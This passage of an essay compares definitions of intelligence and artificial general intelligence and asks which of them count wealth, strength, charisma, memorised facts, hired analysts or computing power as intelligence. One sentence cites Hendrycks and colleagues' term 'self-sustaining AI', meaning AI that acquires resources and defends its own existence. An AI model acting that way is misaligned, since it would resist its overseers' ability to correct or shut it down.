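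Only the complaint about mechanisms bears on money. Requiring new goals doesn't exclude wealth, because savings are especially useful when something unexpected happens. Even the reference to mechanisms excludes wealth only if it is read sympathetically, since a billionaire who pays someone to solve a new problem is using perception and thought, though not only those. Gignac and Szodorai also give a version for testing, which refers to a new standardised task with objectively correct answers, and they explain that everyone who takes the test must have the same opportunity to perform. This version handles the billionaire case better than the abstract one, because money doesn't help someone who has to solve a puzzle alone.

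They reject adaptation as a definition of intelligence for much the same reason that Aird questioned success. Human skin adapts to the sun by tanning, but tanning isn't a cognitive ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Hendrycks and colleagues score this on ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and general knowledge, each worth 10% of the total. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to test the mind rather than the equipment it senses and acts with. They acknowledge that this excludes the bodily abilities in Gardner's theory.

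They still include some physical abilities. A natural, responsive voice is worth 3% of the total, and moving a pointer quickly, for example with a mouse, is worth 1%. Reaction times also count. Legg and Hutter recount that Francis Galton's early tests measured reaction times and physical coordination, among other things, before Alfred Binet turned to more complex mental tasks in 1905.

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, ranks systems by the percentage of people they outperform. A percentile doesn't specify which tasks count, so if they included weightlifting, a forklift would do very well on that part. Morris and colleagues therefore concentrate on cognitive tasks. They say physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. The follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), adds detail to this restriction with a taxonomy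 of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

### The seven cases compared

The table shows whether each wording counts the change as a gain in intelligence. "Partly" means that it counts only some forms of the change. The last row is Legg and Hutter's sentence with an added note that the agent is only whatever chooses the actions, and that its body, its property and other people belong to the environment.

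| Wording | Billion dollars | Muscles | Charisma | Powerful friends | Memorised facts | Hired analyst | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's sentence, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| McCarthy's "computational part" | No | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Ngo's cognitive tasks | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
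| Aird's plan criterion | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Aird and Shovelain's intellectual abilities or beliefs | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Gignac and Szodorai's new goals | No | No | Partly | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| The sentence with the note | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |

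These are judgements about what the words most naturally mean, and few of the proposals discuss all seven cases.

**Charisma** is difficult because it combines ways of thinking, such as understanding what an audience wants to hear, with other traits, such as a handsome face. Most of the wordings can separate the two. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, have no category for social skill, but they test whether a system can work out what other people believe and recognise emotions in faces.

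Aird and Shovelain's wording works less well here. They list persuasive ability as power and the ability to coordinate with others as intelligence, but someone who talks two rivals into working together uses both. The plan criterion alone doesn't settle whether an ability is power or intelligence either. Aird gives charisma as an example of something that mainly helps carry out plans, but it can also help someone find out that a plan is bad, because people tell a charming colleague things they wouldn't tell anyone else.

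Aird and Shovelain count memorised facts as intelligence if they help the actor pursue what it values. Knowing the presidents' dates would therefore make a quiz contestant slightly more intelligent, but would hardly change the intelligence of most other people. Hendrycks and colleagues give history 2% of the total score, whether or not the system has any use for it.

Gignac and Szodorai separate intelligence from expertise, which comes from practice. They describe a student who trained himself to repeat back strings of digits. A typical adult can manage about seven, but he reached 68 after about 250 hours and 106 after another 350. Such training doesn't carry over to other abilities, and in one study practice with digits didn't even help people remember letters. So it seems right not to call the student's improvement a gain in intelligence, and memorising the presidents' dates is much the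 same. But Gignac and Szodorai also use a vocabulary question as an example of proper scoring in an intelligence test, and picking the right meaning of "ambiguous" requires having met the word before. Their model of intelligence includes general knowledge too, so the table has "unclear" for facts, although their emphasis on new goals suggests "no".

Whether McCarthy's definition counts a stored fact as intelligence depends on whether the fact is part of a computation or only something the computation uses. McCarthy thought that people differ intellectually in speed, short-term memory and the ability to form accurate long-term memories, which favours counting the ability to memorise the dates rather than the dates themselves.

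**A hired analyst** is a hard case for any wording that doesn't specify whose thinking counts, because the analyst's work is computational, cognitive and intellectual, and it helps the employer choose plans. Aird's criterion even refers to "capabilities or resources" that help with choosing, so a literal reader could count the analyst as part of the employer's intelligence. Aird and Shovelain use the example of a foundation and treat hiring analysts as using power to buy intelligence. That is natural for an organisation, since its employees are part of it, but less natural for a person, who only gets good advice.

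Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, and call it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a search tool to make up for unreliable memory, since the tool hides the weakness without removing it. They don't discuss human advisers, but by the same reasoning, an analyst who makes up for an employer's poor judgement would not add to the employer's intelligence.

**Computing power** counts as intelligence under almost every wording, because an agent that can do more computation can usually solve more problems. McCarthy had reservations about this, though his definition doesn't include them. He wrote that chess programs substitute a lot of computation for understanding, and that when a computer needs far more computation than a person to do equally well, its designers haven't understood how to do the task efficiently. He also thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for intelligence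 if people had known how to program them. Someone who shares this view could call a program with more processors more capable but no cleverer. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, faster processors can raise the 10% of the score that depends on speed, but they won't by themselves give a system long-term memory.

### What the restrictions cost

The short repairs depend on a word, such as "mental" or "computational", that itself needs defining, which is why Legg and Hutter avoided "mental". McCarthy concedes that we can't yet say in general which computational procedures we want to call intelligent. "Computational" may also cover more of the body than he intended. *Intelligence as Computation* quotes a definition of "physical intelligence" as building sensing, control, memory and even computation into an agent's body. A robot hand with soft fingers can adjust to the shape of a cup without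 a processor working out where each finger should go. If that counts as computation, a better hand can increase a robot's intelligence, though greater lifting strength still can't.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely avoid this vagueness by listing what they test, but their list comes from more than a century of tests on humans. They give hearing and sound 10% of the total, so a system that handles only text and images can't score above 90%, however well it reasons. Legg and Hutter mention a similar worry about testing people, from David Wechsler, who thought Binet's tests relied too much on language and put deaf people at a disadvantage.

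The difficulty is worse with animals and machines. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a visual test could make them look stupid. Repeating back digits may reveal something about a child, but as McCarthy notes, it is trivial for even a very limited computer. A list of abilities can therefore exclude strength and wealth and still be a poor way to compare agents that aren't human. Gignac and Szodorai also object that a list gives examples of intelligence without identifying what they have in common.

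Aird's plan criterion doesn't need a list or a definition of "mental", and it can apply to a charity as easily as to a person. But it leaves unclear whether charm, well-informed friends and bought advice count as intelligence. This matters less to someone deciding whether to fund a charity than to someone designing a test, because a funder can ask whether the grant is likely to improve the charity's plans without deciding whether the improvement counts as the charity's own intelligence.

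### When money or strength belongs in the definition

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence refer to economic value on purpose. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work". This definition doesn't count wealth, because a system could own a billion dollars and still be bad at the work. But it does count strength and dexterity to some extent, since people get paid to build houses and lift patients.

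Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a different standard for artificial general intelligence, AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Under a revised agreement that the two companies announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence. The panel would have to consider what the term means, while an accountant could check the profit standard without doing so.

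A profit threshold is better than a wealth threshold because an AI system that was given $100 billion wouldn't have generated any profit. Profit, like Bill Gates's self-made fortune, is evidence of ability, but weak evidence unless we know what the earner started with. Two trillion dollars in bonds paying 5% would produce $100 billion a year without anyone making a clever decision. To compare two investors' abilities, we would have to give them the same money and opportunities, much as Gignac and Szodorai require for a test.

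Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies can also make enormous sums. The iPhone generates billions of dollars but isn't generally intelligent. The profit shows that somebody did something valuable, in this case Apple's designers and engineers rather than the phone.

Hendrycks and colleagues use separate terms for economic and practical power. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, and "self-sustaining AI" can acquire resources and defend its own existence. They point out that some of these kinds of AI could arrive before artificial general intelligence. A writer can use these terms to express worry about a machine gaining wealth without calling the machine more intelligent.

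*Physical AI* (2026) deliberately includes the body. Its goal is "physical artificial general intelligence", which must act effectively across different tasks, environments and bodies, and learn more when its existing knowledge isn't enough. A stronger arm could help with some of the tasks, but one very strong arm would add little overall because the system has to work with different bodies. Even under this definition, intelligence is mostly a matter of good control.

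### A note beside the sentence

The easiest repair is to leave Legg and Hutter's sentence as it is and print their assumption next to it, as in the last row of the table. In his exchange with Turner, Aird himself suggested that this might answer the objection. The note takes about twenty words and doesn't use "mental" or "cognitive", so the definition can still apply to dogs and computer programs. It also makes the sentence match the equation more closely.

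Ngo's exchange suggests that readers need the note. The reader who questioned his wording knew Legg and Hutter's definition well enough to quote it and argue about its meaning, but didn't know that their environments include the goal. If such a reader can miss part of the assumption, someone who finds the sentence in a list of 71 definitions has little chance of guessing the rest.

The note needs careful wording. A person's brain is part of their body, so "the body belongs to the environment" can't be literally true if the brain does the choosing. The note also doesn't settle how to treat Otto's notebook or a rented processor. It doesn't make the sentence equivalent to the equation either, under which taking a good course doesn't raise a person's score.

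People quote the definition without the surrounding text, as Legg and Hutter did in their collection of definitions, so a note is easier to lose than a word inside the sentence. In a technical paper with the equation on the next page, the note works better because it explains what the mathematics does. For a definition that people will repeat on its own, adding "cognitive" is safer, even though nobody can say exactly what counts as cognitive.
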